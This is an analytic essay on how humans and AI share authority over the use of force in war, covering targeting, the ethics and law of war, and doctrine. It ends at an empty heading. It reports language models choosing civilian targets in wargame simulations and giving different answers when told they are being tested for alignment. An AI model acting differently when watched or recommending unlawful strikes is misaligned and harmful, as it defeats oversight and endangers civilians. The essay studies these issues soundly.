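# Shared decision authority between humans and AI in warfare: ethics, law and doctrine

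## What does it mean for people and AI to share decision authority in war?

People and AI systems share decision authority in war when each settles part of a decision about using force, such as whether to attack a particular building. Partly autonomous weapons predate the present wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Software has since taken on work that comes before an attack, such as sorting sensor data, finding possible targets and proposing how to strike them. *Beyond Automation* (Zieliński, 2025) describes this as a change from tool to team member. Autopilots and radar-controlled guns followed fixed rules, whereas newer systems can draw up, assess and modify a plan during an operation.

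Armed forces therefore have to settle which parts of a decision a machine may take over, and how much a person must know and be able to do for that person's approval to count. Better sensors and algorithms change the problem, but people disagree about whether such improvements can solve it.

### Authority, control and responsibility

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a decision that binds a force. A brigade commander who may approve a strike has this authority, but the analyst who found the target does not, however sure the analyst is. Control is the practical power to steer what happens or to stop it, and responsibility is being answerable for the result. One person often has all three, which is why people confuse the terms, but a person can have one without the others. A commander who loses the radio link to a drone still has the authority to call off its attack but no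 longer has control over it. An engineer who sets the score at which software flags a vehicle as suspicious has some control over who is attacked, but no authority over that decision.

Delegation means passing part of a decision to a subordinate or a machine while remaining accountable for it. Armies have always relied on it. Under mission command, a doctrine common in Western forces, superiors state a mission's purpose and limits and let subordinates decide how to carry it out.

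Commanders can delegate to two kinds of machine. A decision-support system filters information or recommends options to a person who formally decides. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes descriptive uses (collecting and presenting data), predictive uses (estimating what will happen) and prescriptive uses (advising on what to do). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish the two by the operator's role, since decision support is designed to let people accept, revise or reject its output. They also argue that people may have very little of this power in practice, especially when time is short.

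States have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The US categories come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Between decision support and full autonomy, it places semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive also requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to these rules, and a week later US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would address the risks if a quick revision curtailed that judgment.

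International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies however humans and AI divide the decisions. Attackers must aim only at military targets (distinction). They must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality). They must also take whatever steps are feasible to check the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm (precautions).

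### One strike, from sensor to damage assessment

Suppose a brigade is taking rocket fire from somewhere inside a town. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the six phases of the US joint targeting cycle. Staffs often return to earlier phases as they work through it. In the first phase, the commander sets the objective, which here is to stop the rockets. The other five, as named in the Joint Chiefs of Staff training guide, are target development and prioritization, capabilities analysis, commander's decision and force assignment, mission planning and force execution, and targeting assessment.

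Over two days, drones and radar record 6,000 vehicle movements. Nobody could watch all the video, so image-recognition software screens it for trucks that look like launchers, and another program compares their routes with the launch sites and with intercepted phone signals. Twelve trucks score above 0.8 and go on to the analysts. Months earlier, someone chose the images used to train the software to recognize launchers, and someone set the threshold at 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would have produced thirty trucks, and one of 0.9 only four. The analysts will not consider the other 5,988 movements, or any launcher that was parked out of the drones' view.

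The software next ranks the twelve and assembles a file on each, with its location, its usual movements and the reasons for suspicion. An analyst nominates the first on the list, formally proposing it as a target. It is a truck that is parked overnight in a walled yard beside a bakery. The use of AI is most contested at this stage of the cycle. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* draws on reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 to argue that such systems already help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude human involvement in decisions that matter legally. In the invented case, the file is now titled "Launcher 4", and the possibility that the truck delivers flour may appear only several pages in or be left out.

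Planners then choose a weapon for the target, which they call weaponeering, and estimate the civilian harm. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* applies decision support to stages of the US air tasking cycle, including weaponeering. Here the software compares bombs, fuses and angles of attack, and estimates that a strike would kill two civilians at 3 a.m. or nine at 7 a.m., when the bakery opens. Those estimates are based on a pre-war census. They leave out the families who have since moved into the bakery's cellar and the damage to neighbouring houses if the truck is full of rockets.

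A legal adviser reviews the proposal. AI can help by retrieving the rules of engagement, flagging a clinic two streets away or drafting the written opinion. But the adviser is reading the same file as everyone else. The adviser can easily judge whether a rocket launcher is a lawful target, but it is harder to judge whether this truck is a rocket launcher, and the file makes that question look already answered. The score of 0.87 helps less than it seems to because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, a test result describes a system's accuracy statistically and does not allow anyone to predict how it will behave in a given case.

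Finally the commander sees a screen with an image, a score, a proposed bomb, a casualty estimate, the legal opinion and a six-minute countdown to when the software predicts the truck will leave. The commander may approve, refuse or ask for more. Formally, commanders remain the final approval authority under the US Army's targeting manual, as Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes it. But the commander started by asking who was firing and what to do about it, and is now deciding only whether to hit this truck with this bomb before it drives off. Nobody on the staff developed the option of following the truck to wherever it loads.

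After the strike, software compares overhead pictures taken before and after it and marks the vehicle as destroyed. Those pictures will not easily show whether the vehicle carried rockets or who was in the cellar. If the unit records it as a confirmed launcher and later uses that record to retrain the software, an unverified judgement will influence the selection of the next twelve trucks.

Human staffs also narrow a commander's choices, and commanders could not work otherwise. But a commander can ask a staff officer why the flour explanation was dropped and expect a reason. If software dropped it, the reason may lie in training data that nobody in the headquarters has seen. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins* argues that people who lose control over which choices they see lose control over the reasoning itself. That goes too far if a commander has the time and the means to demand other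 options, but it is nearly right when only six minutes are left.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". In Bode's account, a human in the loop has to authorise each release of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. A human on the loop supervises while the system detects targets and fires on its own, and may have only a short time to veto. When the human is out of the loop (Bode writes "off the loop"), the whole process runs without human involvement or oversight. The first two labels match the US categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons fairly well, and the last matches autonomous weapons.

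A label such as "on the loop" can describe a unit's procedures rather than its hardware, so the same machine can change category if the unit changes how it uses it. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

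Even with a settled procedure, the boundary between human and machine decisions can be unclear. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected.

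A larger problem is that the labels describe who acts last. The strike on the truck had a human in the loop throughout, although software had picked one vehicle out of thousands and framed the choice. When an operator watches a gun that fires automatically at incoming rockets, inside an area that officers have drawn and cleared, the human is only "on the loop", yet people may have decided far more of what matters. Bode objects that thinking in loops focuses attention on the end of a decision and away from earlier stages such as preparing the data, so that the person at the end may be there only for show.

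The wording matters in current policy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, foresees a move from humans in the loop to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the final approval is the only decision that counts as critical.

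### Formal and real authority

A distinction from economics describes the commander's position more exactly. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is about firms, where a board may hold the right to decide but still approve whatever the managers propose.

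In their model a superior and an adviser must choose one project from several, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that neither would pick blindly. The superior finds out what is best with probability E, and the adviser, independently, with probability e. A superior who knows what is best chooses it, whatever the adviser thinks. One who does not know accepts the adviser's proposal, provided that the adviser has found something to propose. If neither knows, they do nothing. So the adviser effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. Some illustrative values:

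| Superior informed (E) | Adviser informed (e) | Superior decides | Adviser decides | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.891 | 0.009 |

A commander with little time and a good system is in the third row. The commander holds all of the formal authority but exercises it independently in one case out of ten. With a better system, the commander moves to the fourth row, where the machine's share is even larger.

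It can be reasonable for a superior to accept advice that they cannot check. Suppose the superior finds out which project is best with probability E, and the adviser finds their own favourite with probability e. Let B be the value to the superior of the best project, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that value that the adviser's favourite yields on average. A superior who accepts the advice when they have not found out for themselves can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, before counting the effort of finding out. With E = 0.1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.8, this is about 0.75B. A superior who refused every proposal that they could not check would get 0.1B. Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency reduce a superior's real authority, since both leave less time to find out. The superior also gains less from finding out when the adviser is better informed. With α at 0.8, the value of the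 superior's own knowledge falls from 0.6B to 0.28B as e rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system which proposes the menu of options can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The distinction fits AI imperfectly because Aghion and Tirole's adviser is a person with interests, who works harder when his superior cannot overrule him. This is their main reason for handing over formal authority, but a machine needs no such incentive. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) rebuilt the model with an AI that learns without extra effort, and found that the human may instead "fall asleep at the wheel". Human attention drops as the AI improves, though less if the human has the final decision. With their simplest cost function, raising the AI's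 chance of finding the answer from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the human's chance from 0.5 to 0.1 if the AI has the final decision. If the human has it, and values the AI's choice at 0.8 of their own, the human's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.28.

A machine with no interests of its own can also depart from what its commander wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that poor alignment with their users' aims can still do damage. Software tuned never to miss a launcher will also give high scores to harmless vehicles such as flour trucks, and some of them will be attacked. Someone chose that tuning, which is why *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) attributes the gap between formal and real authority to the people who design and configure the system.

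Other assumptions in the model also fail, which makes the 0.81 too optimistic. Aghion and Tirole's adviser admits it when he knows nothing, while Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" as a typical trait of machines. If the system always offers its best guess, and the commander cannot tell a guess from a finding, the 0.09 of cases that should end in no action end in a strike. The model also treats the superior's knowledge as independent of the adviser's. A commander who relies on the same drone feed as the software is likely to be wrong when the software is wrong, so he may not be much of a check even in the remaining 0.10 of cases.

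Lastly, in the model a superior who knows better always overrules. Real officers have automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. This would raise the machine's share above 0.81. Officers who distrust the system and reject sound advice would lower it.

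## Can better engineering settle who decides?

Zieliński concludes that the ethical and doctrinal problems of shared authority "cannot be solved through technical design alone" and also call for moral inquiry, strong law, and institutions that support human judgement and restraint. He does not derive this step by step, and the word "alone" makes it easy to accept. A stronger claim, and one more worth testing, is that even a system that made far fewer mistakes than people would not settle who should decide.

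Four reasons might support the claim that better engineering cannot settle who decides. Choosing an error rate always involves a value judgement. There is no agreed scale for measuring proportionality. A specification cannot determine how a unit will use a machine. And being good at a task is different from having the right to decide. These reasons vary in strength, and engineers have a serious reply to each.

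### The ethical governor

The best-known engineering answer is the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed in the 2000s. Soldiers under stress sometimes commit crimes. Arkin argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and, because it has no life to protect, can hold fire until it has better evidence. He expected that robots might behave better than soldiers in future, but did not think they could yet.

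Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a component, the governor, that checks each lethal action the rest of the system proposes. An action goes ahead only if it lies within a permitted set. Otherwise the governor replaces it with no action, notifies the planning software so that it can try again, and warns the operator which constraint the action might have broken. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the governor checks prohibitions first. If none applies, it looks for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to destroy the target with as little damage around it as possible. In the invented strike on the truck beside the bakery, it might reject a large bomb and choose a small missile fired from the far side of the yard.

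This design has strengths. It does not get tired, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that systems of this type can report which constraint stopped them. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) also built a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission and examined what would follow from letting operators override the system. According to the science writer Paul Hyman, the plan included sending a message to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department would ever use the architecture.

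Later researchers have extended the idea. A governor that checks one action at a time could approve a hundred strikes while the total harm grows, so *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes tracking how far a system's overall behaviour over time has departed from what is acceptable. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a way to rate a weapon's legal and ethical readiness.

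The usual objection is that the governor depends on targets having been classified correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies people correctly when fighters wear no uniforms. Similarly, if a flour truck is misclassified as a launcher, even a governor that follows its rules perfectly will apply the rules for attacking launchers to the truck. Better sensors and software could answer this objection, so it does not show that there is a limit to what engineering can settle. To show that, one has to ask how sure the system should be before it treats the truck as a launcher.

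### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that a target is lawful, given the evidence. Let L1 be the loss from a wrongful strike and L2 the loss from sparing a lawful target, and assume for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. A strike is wrongful with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L1. Holding fire has an expected loss of pL2. Striking is the better choice when

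(1 − p)L1 < pL2

Adding pL1 to both sides gives L1 < p(L1 + L2), so the rule is:

strike only if p > L1/(L1 + L2)

Let p be the probability that a target is legitimate. If a wrongful strike and a missed target are equally bad, the threshold for striking is p = 0.5. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Engineers can improve the estimate of p, but no sensor can measure how much worse one mistake is than the other. A unit that sets its threshold at 0.8 is treating a wrongful strike as four times as bad as a missed target, even if nobody there has discussed the ratio.

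The result also depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose a force screens 10,000 people, of whom 2% are combatants. Its software flags 90% of the combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the civilians (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Civilians | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The software classifies about 95% of people correctly, but only 27% of the people it flags are combatants. A force that attacked everyone flagged would be acting on a p of 0.27. The rule allows this only if missing a combatant is at least about 2.7 times as bad as killing a civilian, a ratio few officers would openly defend.

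Better engineering would help a great deal here. To raise the share of combatants on the list to 90% without missing more of them, the software could wrongly flag only 20 civilians. That requires a specificity of 99.8%, which is a clear technical target. But if the force used the original software, unchanged, in a district where only 0.2% of people are combatants, it would flag 18 combatants and 499 civilians. Whoever decides where to use the software therefore influences the error rate as much as the people who built it do.

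A good reply to the threshold argument is that a government could choose the ratio, publish it and have engineers build it in. The machine would then apply a human value judgement, and more evenly than tired officers would. Human commanders also use some ratio, usually without stating it, so making it explicit would be an improvement. The argument therefore shows that someone with authority has to choose the ratio, but not that a person has to decide each case.

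The reply works best when each case is much like the last, as with radar-guided guns that shoot down incoming rockets. In a town, the loss from sparing a man with a rifle differs from the loss from sparing a crew about to fire into a market, and officials would have to foresee such differences when they set the ratios.

### Weighing civilian lives against military advantage

Even a commander who knows for certain that the truck holds rockets must still judge proportionality, which here means whether destroying the truck justifies the two civilian deaths that the software predicts. Software can estimate the deaths, and perhaps how many rockets the launcher would have fired, but it cannot determine from the data how to weigh one against the other, because people disagree about that.

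Military advantage is also hard to measure on its own. The value of a bridge, for example, depends on whether a force plans to cross it tomorrow or its government is about to accept a ceasefire. Such intentions may exist only in a few people's heads and may change within hours.

Armed forces have used estimates of civilian harm to decide who must approve a strike. US planners estimate a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths to expect from a strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two thresholds, drawn from earlier research into leaked documents and testimony. In Iraq in 2003, a strike with an estimate of 30 or more needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported threshold for urban strikes was 35. An estimate below the threshold did not make the expected deaths acceptable for any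 particular target.

Engineers could copy experts' answers if experts agreed in practice. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Unreliable Protection*. Their sample included 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Unlike laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to the factors that should matter, but they did not agree on the numbers. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, describes wide disagreement among experts over how many civilians an attack on a legitimate target may kill, and expresses doubt that they can offer practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

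Averaging people's answers helps when they make random errors about a fact. These experts hold different moral views, so an engineer who builds in the average of their answers may be building in a view that none of them holds.

In one recent test of language models, engineers got round the problem by having people supply a standard, which the models then applied fairly well. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a model's battle plan is proportionate. Three experts in military law first turned the principle into checklists based on past cases, and language models then applied them. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the checklists matched the human experts' verdicts 88.9% of the time on average, against 71.1% without them.

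The experts' disagreement should also worry anyone who wants to leave the matter to human judgement. If one commander would accept five civilian deaths to hit a target and another would accept fifty, whether civilians survive depends on who is on duty. A machine could remove this inconsistency by applying one standard everywhere, but any mistake in that standard would also apply everywhere. Choosing the standard would be one of the gravest decisions of the war.

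If two weapons are equally likely to destroy the launcher and one would kill fewer people, the choice is easy because it doesn't require weighing lives against military advantage. The second step of Arkin's governor is well suited to making that choice. But that weighing is necessary when the weapon that would kill fewer people is also less reliable.

### What tests of language models have found

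In 2020, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* stated that no known ethical governor could judge whether a response was proportional. Language models can now at least attempt this judgment, since they can read a description of a battle and produce a reasoned plan. How well they do depends heavily on the task used to test them.

AI models do best when they only have to know the rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that Mavi and colleagues sent eight models 322 requests that plainly broke the law of war, such as asking for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, mostly small or older, on 519 multiple-choice questions about military law and ethics, and the best scored 95.4%. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military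 advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer from the wording of the rule without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive.

Drinkall examined what language models do as a crisis develops. Each simulation put six imaginary countries in an air conflict, with one model playing all six. On each of 14 turns, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30. Half were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as ports, and five on purely civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps. The rest included diplomacy, cyber operations and military posturing. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1: ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

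LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7%. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 civilian strikes per run, respectively. These figures varied little by region. Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks. The mean expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

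The study may have encouraged the models to choose strikes by offering so many, as Drinkall acknowledges, and it has no human players for comparison. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets rarely relative to the 252 actions that six countries, with three actions a turn, can take in a run. Still, bombing a hospital is clearly unacceptable, and a staff officer who proposed it in one exercise out of six would probably be dismissed.

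Newer models have done better on a different test. In January and February 2026, Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 situations adapted from wars since 1945 and measured how often the models' plans respected the legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied 31.0% to 38.5% of the time. Letting models reason before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

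One weakness of that test is that three of the nine models tested also acted as judges. Another is that it compared models only with each other, so it is hard to say whether 92% is better or worse than a tired human staff would manage. The models also did much worse with poor information. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's decision-quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to follow one of the conflicting reports and ignore the others.

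A third experiment casts doubt on how well any such score predicts behavior in real use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt included a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The factor with the largest effect on the ratings also changed, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths in 12. The scenario was deliberately simple and had no operational detail, but an army that certifies a system on its test results should know whether the system behaves the same way when it isn't told that it is being tested.

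Engineers may well fix many of these faults, and the leading models are improving quickly. The tests also show that buying a system involves a moral choice. Drinkall argues that choosing between models means choosing a legal and moral risk profile. Better engineering can improve the options, but someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

### Workload, incentives and orders

Two units can use machines built to the same specification in very different ways. Suppose the 670 flagged people go to one officer for review. At six minutes each, the job takes 67 hours. If headquarters wants the list by morning, the officer can spend 20 seconds on each and finish in under four hours. The screen, software and approval button are identical in both cases, but the officer has far less real authority over the result in the second. Zieliński lists fatigue and organisational pressure among the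 factors that weaken human supervision. He also describes a worry about "ethical outsourcing", in which operators assume the machine has taken care of the rules and stop feeling responsible for them.

Orders can change even more, without any change to the design. After a week of heavy losses, a commander might lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, declare a district hostile, or start judging officers by how many targets they approve, any of which would change who dies.

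Engineers can resist some of this by locking the threshold, limiting the number of cases an officer may receive in an hour, and recording every override. These measures are useful, but somebody must still have the authority to unlock the threshold. If that person is a minister, the design has moved a decision from the brigade to the ministry. That may be a good idea, but it is a decision about command, which engineers have no special authority to make.

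Equipment choices can also make earlier test results inapplicable. Li and colleagues compressed the three small models to reduce their memory use. With the heaviest compression, the legal compliance of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, while its average decision time improved only from 26.8 to 17.1 seconds. If an army approved the full version and then sent the compressed one to the front, its approval would rest on tests of a different system.

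Better machine advice may also weaken commanders' own judgment. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, argue that commanders acquire practical wisdom by deliberating, so a commander who regularly defers to a machine will lose some of it, even if the machine's advice is accurate. They base this argument on Aristotle, not on measurements of officers, and its strength depends on how armies train. Designers can add explanations and confidence levels to encourage commanders to deliberate, but only experiments can show whether these help.

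Of the four reasons, this one fits Zieliński's wording best. Nobody can tell from a system's design alone how real authority is divided, because workload, careers and orders also help to determine it. This doesn't mean that human judgement must always be final.

### Performance and the right to decide

Suppose all these problems have been solved, and the system has a publicly chosen error ratio, a reliable record and a well-run unit around it, and kills fewer civilians than people do. Many supporters of military AI would say this settles who should decide. If human staffs would kill twenty civilians in a campaign and the machine ten, with the same military result, then insisting on human decisions means ten more civilians die, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that to their families.

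Some evidence suggests that AI could save lives. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites a review that sorted more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm into twelve pathways involving misidentification or collateral damage. The review found four ways AI might help, such as warning forces that civilians have moved into an area. All four would help people perceive, remember or understand, so they support using AI to inform the person deciding, but do not yet support transferring authority to AI.

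The comparison also has to hold the number of attacks constant. If a human staff carries out 100 strikes and gets 10% of them wrong, ten strikes are wrongful. If software halves the error rate to 5% but finds targets fast enough for 300 strikes, fifteen are wrongful. More civilians may then die despite the lower error rate, and better accuracy cannot determine how many strikes a war needs.

A deeper difficulty is that being right does not give someone the authority to decide. An analyst may be sure of a target and still not be allowed to approve the strike. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of treating expertise as authority. The commander's authority comes from the government that made the appointment, which can remove the commander and has to answer for what the brigade does.

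Performance still matters to authority. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act more in line with the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. On that view, a commander could have a strong reason to defer to a machine with an excellent record, just as a patient defers to a good doctor. This is probably right about deference, but the people in the town never agreed to defer to anyone, and the commander's reasons for trusting the software do not make the software answerable to them.

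States have taken a similar position. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapon systems, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Governments can still delegate many decisions. A government may, for example, let a machine choose when to fire at incoming rockets, and an excellent safety record is a good reason to do so. The machine's permission comes from the government's decision, and the government can withdraw that permission.

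### Tracking and tracing

The most promising attempt to bring moral and technical requirements together is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It sets two conditions for people to have real control over a machine, neither of which requires someone to approve every shot. The first, tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, is that what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

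Engineers can test for tracking by changing a fact that matters, such as the number of families in the bakery's cellar, and checking that the recommendation changes. They can then change something irrelevant and check that it doesn't. The software in the invented strike fails the first check because it uses a pre-war census. The models in Chupilkin's experiment did badly on the second because a sentence about testing changed their answers, though it has no bearing on whether a war is justified. To support tracing, designers can keep records of each version and setting, and prevent a weapon from arming until a named, trained officer has set its limits.

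However, tracking requires a machine to respond to the relevant people's reasons, and those people may disagree. The commander wants to stop the rockets tonight, the minister wants to keep an ally's support, and the engineer was told never to miss a launcher. Before anyone can build a system that tracks the right reasons, someone has to decide whose reasons take priority, which is again a question of authority. Tracing has a similar gap. A log can show that a particular major approved the limits, but it can't ensure that the major had enough time to understand them or that a court will examine the case.

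Better design can do much more than Zieliński's sentence might suggest. It can reduce mistaken identifications, help find less harmful ways to attack, enforce firm prohibitions and make officials state trade-offs they would rather leave vague. In narrow tasks such as rocket defence, it can make it reasonable to give a system broad authority. But engineers cannot work out from performance data how many civilian lives a launcher is worth, who may set that number, or who must answer for it.

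## Which decisions is it morally acceptable to delegate?

Few people object to letting a machine shoot down incoming rockets, but many object to letting one choose which people to kill, even if it would make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The main argument for delegating such choices is that it would save lives. Critics answer that killing by machine denies its victims' dignity, that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, or that delegation detaches soldiers from the killing they take part in.

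### Fewer mistakes, no fear or revenge

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, makes the fullest version of the outcome-based case. Heller (2023) challenges the idea, common to nearly every critique of autonomous weapons, that they are unacceptable because they are not human. He argues that until people stop fighting wars, they should fight them in whatever way causes the fewest civilian deaths and the least unnecessary suffering among combatants. He also argues that in some kinds of combat, machines will eventually obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. He concludes that armies may use them in those kinds of combat.

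The test compares machines with soldiers, and armies have to apply it to one situation at a time. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to his critics, Heller (2025) puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He thinks machines may soon pass the test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city. He considers soldiers a low standard because fear, fatigue and anger distort their decisions, and no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death. Arkin's case for robots started from the same weaknesses. Renic and Schwarz (2023), who oppose autonomous weapons, also acknowledge human error. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, they cite Larry Lewis's finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan.

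In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. Some of his evidence came from companies selling the technology. One claimed 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, and another used a promotional video to advertise a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither claim shows how a system would perform against an enemy who hides and keeps changing tactics.

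Heller can accept all of this, because his test forbids armies to use the machines if they are worse. But the test is harder to apply than he suggests. Marta Bo, another of his critics, points out that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so a state would struggle to show that its weapon does better. Heller answers with psychological experiments and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. This evidence is useful, but it covers only some of the errors that lead an army to attack the wrong people.

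### Dignity and the freedom not to shoot

The late Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, did much to develop the dignity objection. Heyns (2017) called killing by autonomous weapons "death by algorithm". He started from the premise that every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that nobody may ignore, and argued that only another person can recognise that worth when deciding whether to kill. In his view, letting a machine decide therefore treats the victim as an object and leaves them no chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity.

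But a gunner who fires a shell at a position twenty kilometres away doesn't see the victims either. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether such objections differ from those against long-distance weapons guided by people. Someone also had to program and deploy the autonomous weapon, and that person may have thought about the victims as carefully as any gunner.

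Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, offer a version that is less vulnerable to this problem. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot a half-dressed man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. He declined because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" but like a fellow creature. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its instructions, so an army of such weapons would use force to the full extent that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky think this would be a loss even if the machines followed the law better than soldiers do.

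Heller replies that a soldier who is spared may later kill someone, and that people who can feel pity can also feel hatred. An engineer could also write some mercy into the rules, for instance by forbidding attacks on anyone who is undressed. Shany and Shereshevsky would say that this misses the point, because they value the possibility that a person will refuse for a reason nobody foresaw.

Their argument is persuasive where an attacker could see a person and hold back, but it gives little reason to protect an unmanned radar. *War criminality* (2022), by the campaign group Article 36, draws roughly this line. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles, and on those that nobody can meaningfully control. The line is imperfect because vehicles have crews. Their argument must also be weighed against the outcome-based case, since preserving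 a soldier's chance to be merciful may lead to more civilian deaths.

### Acting for the right reasons

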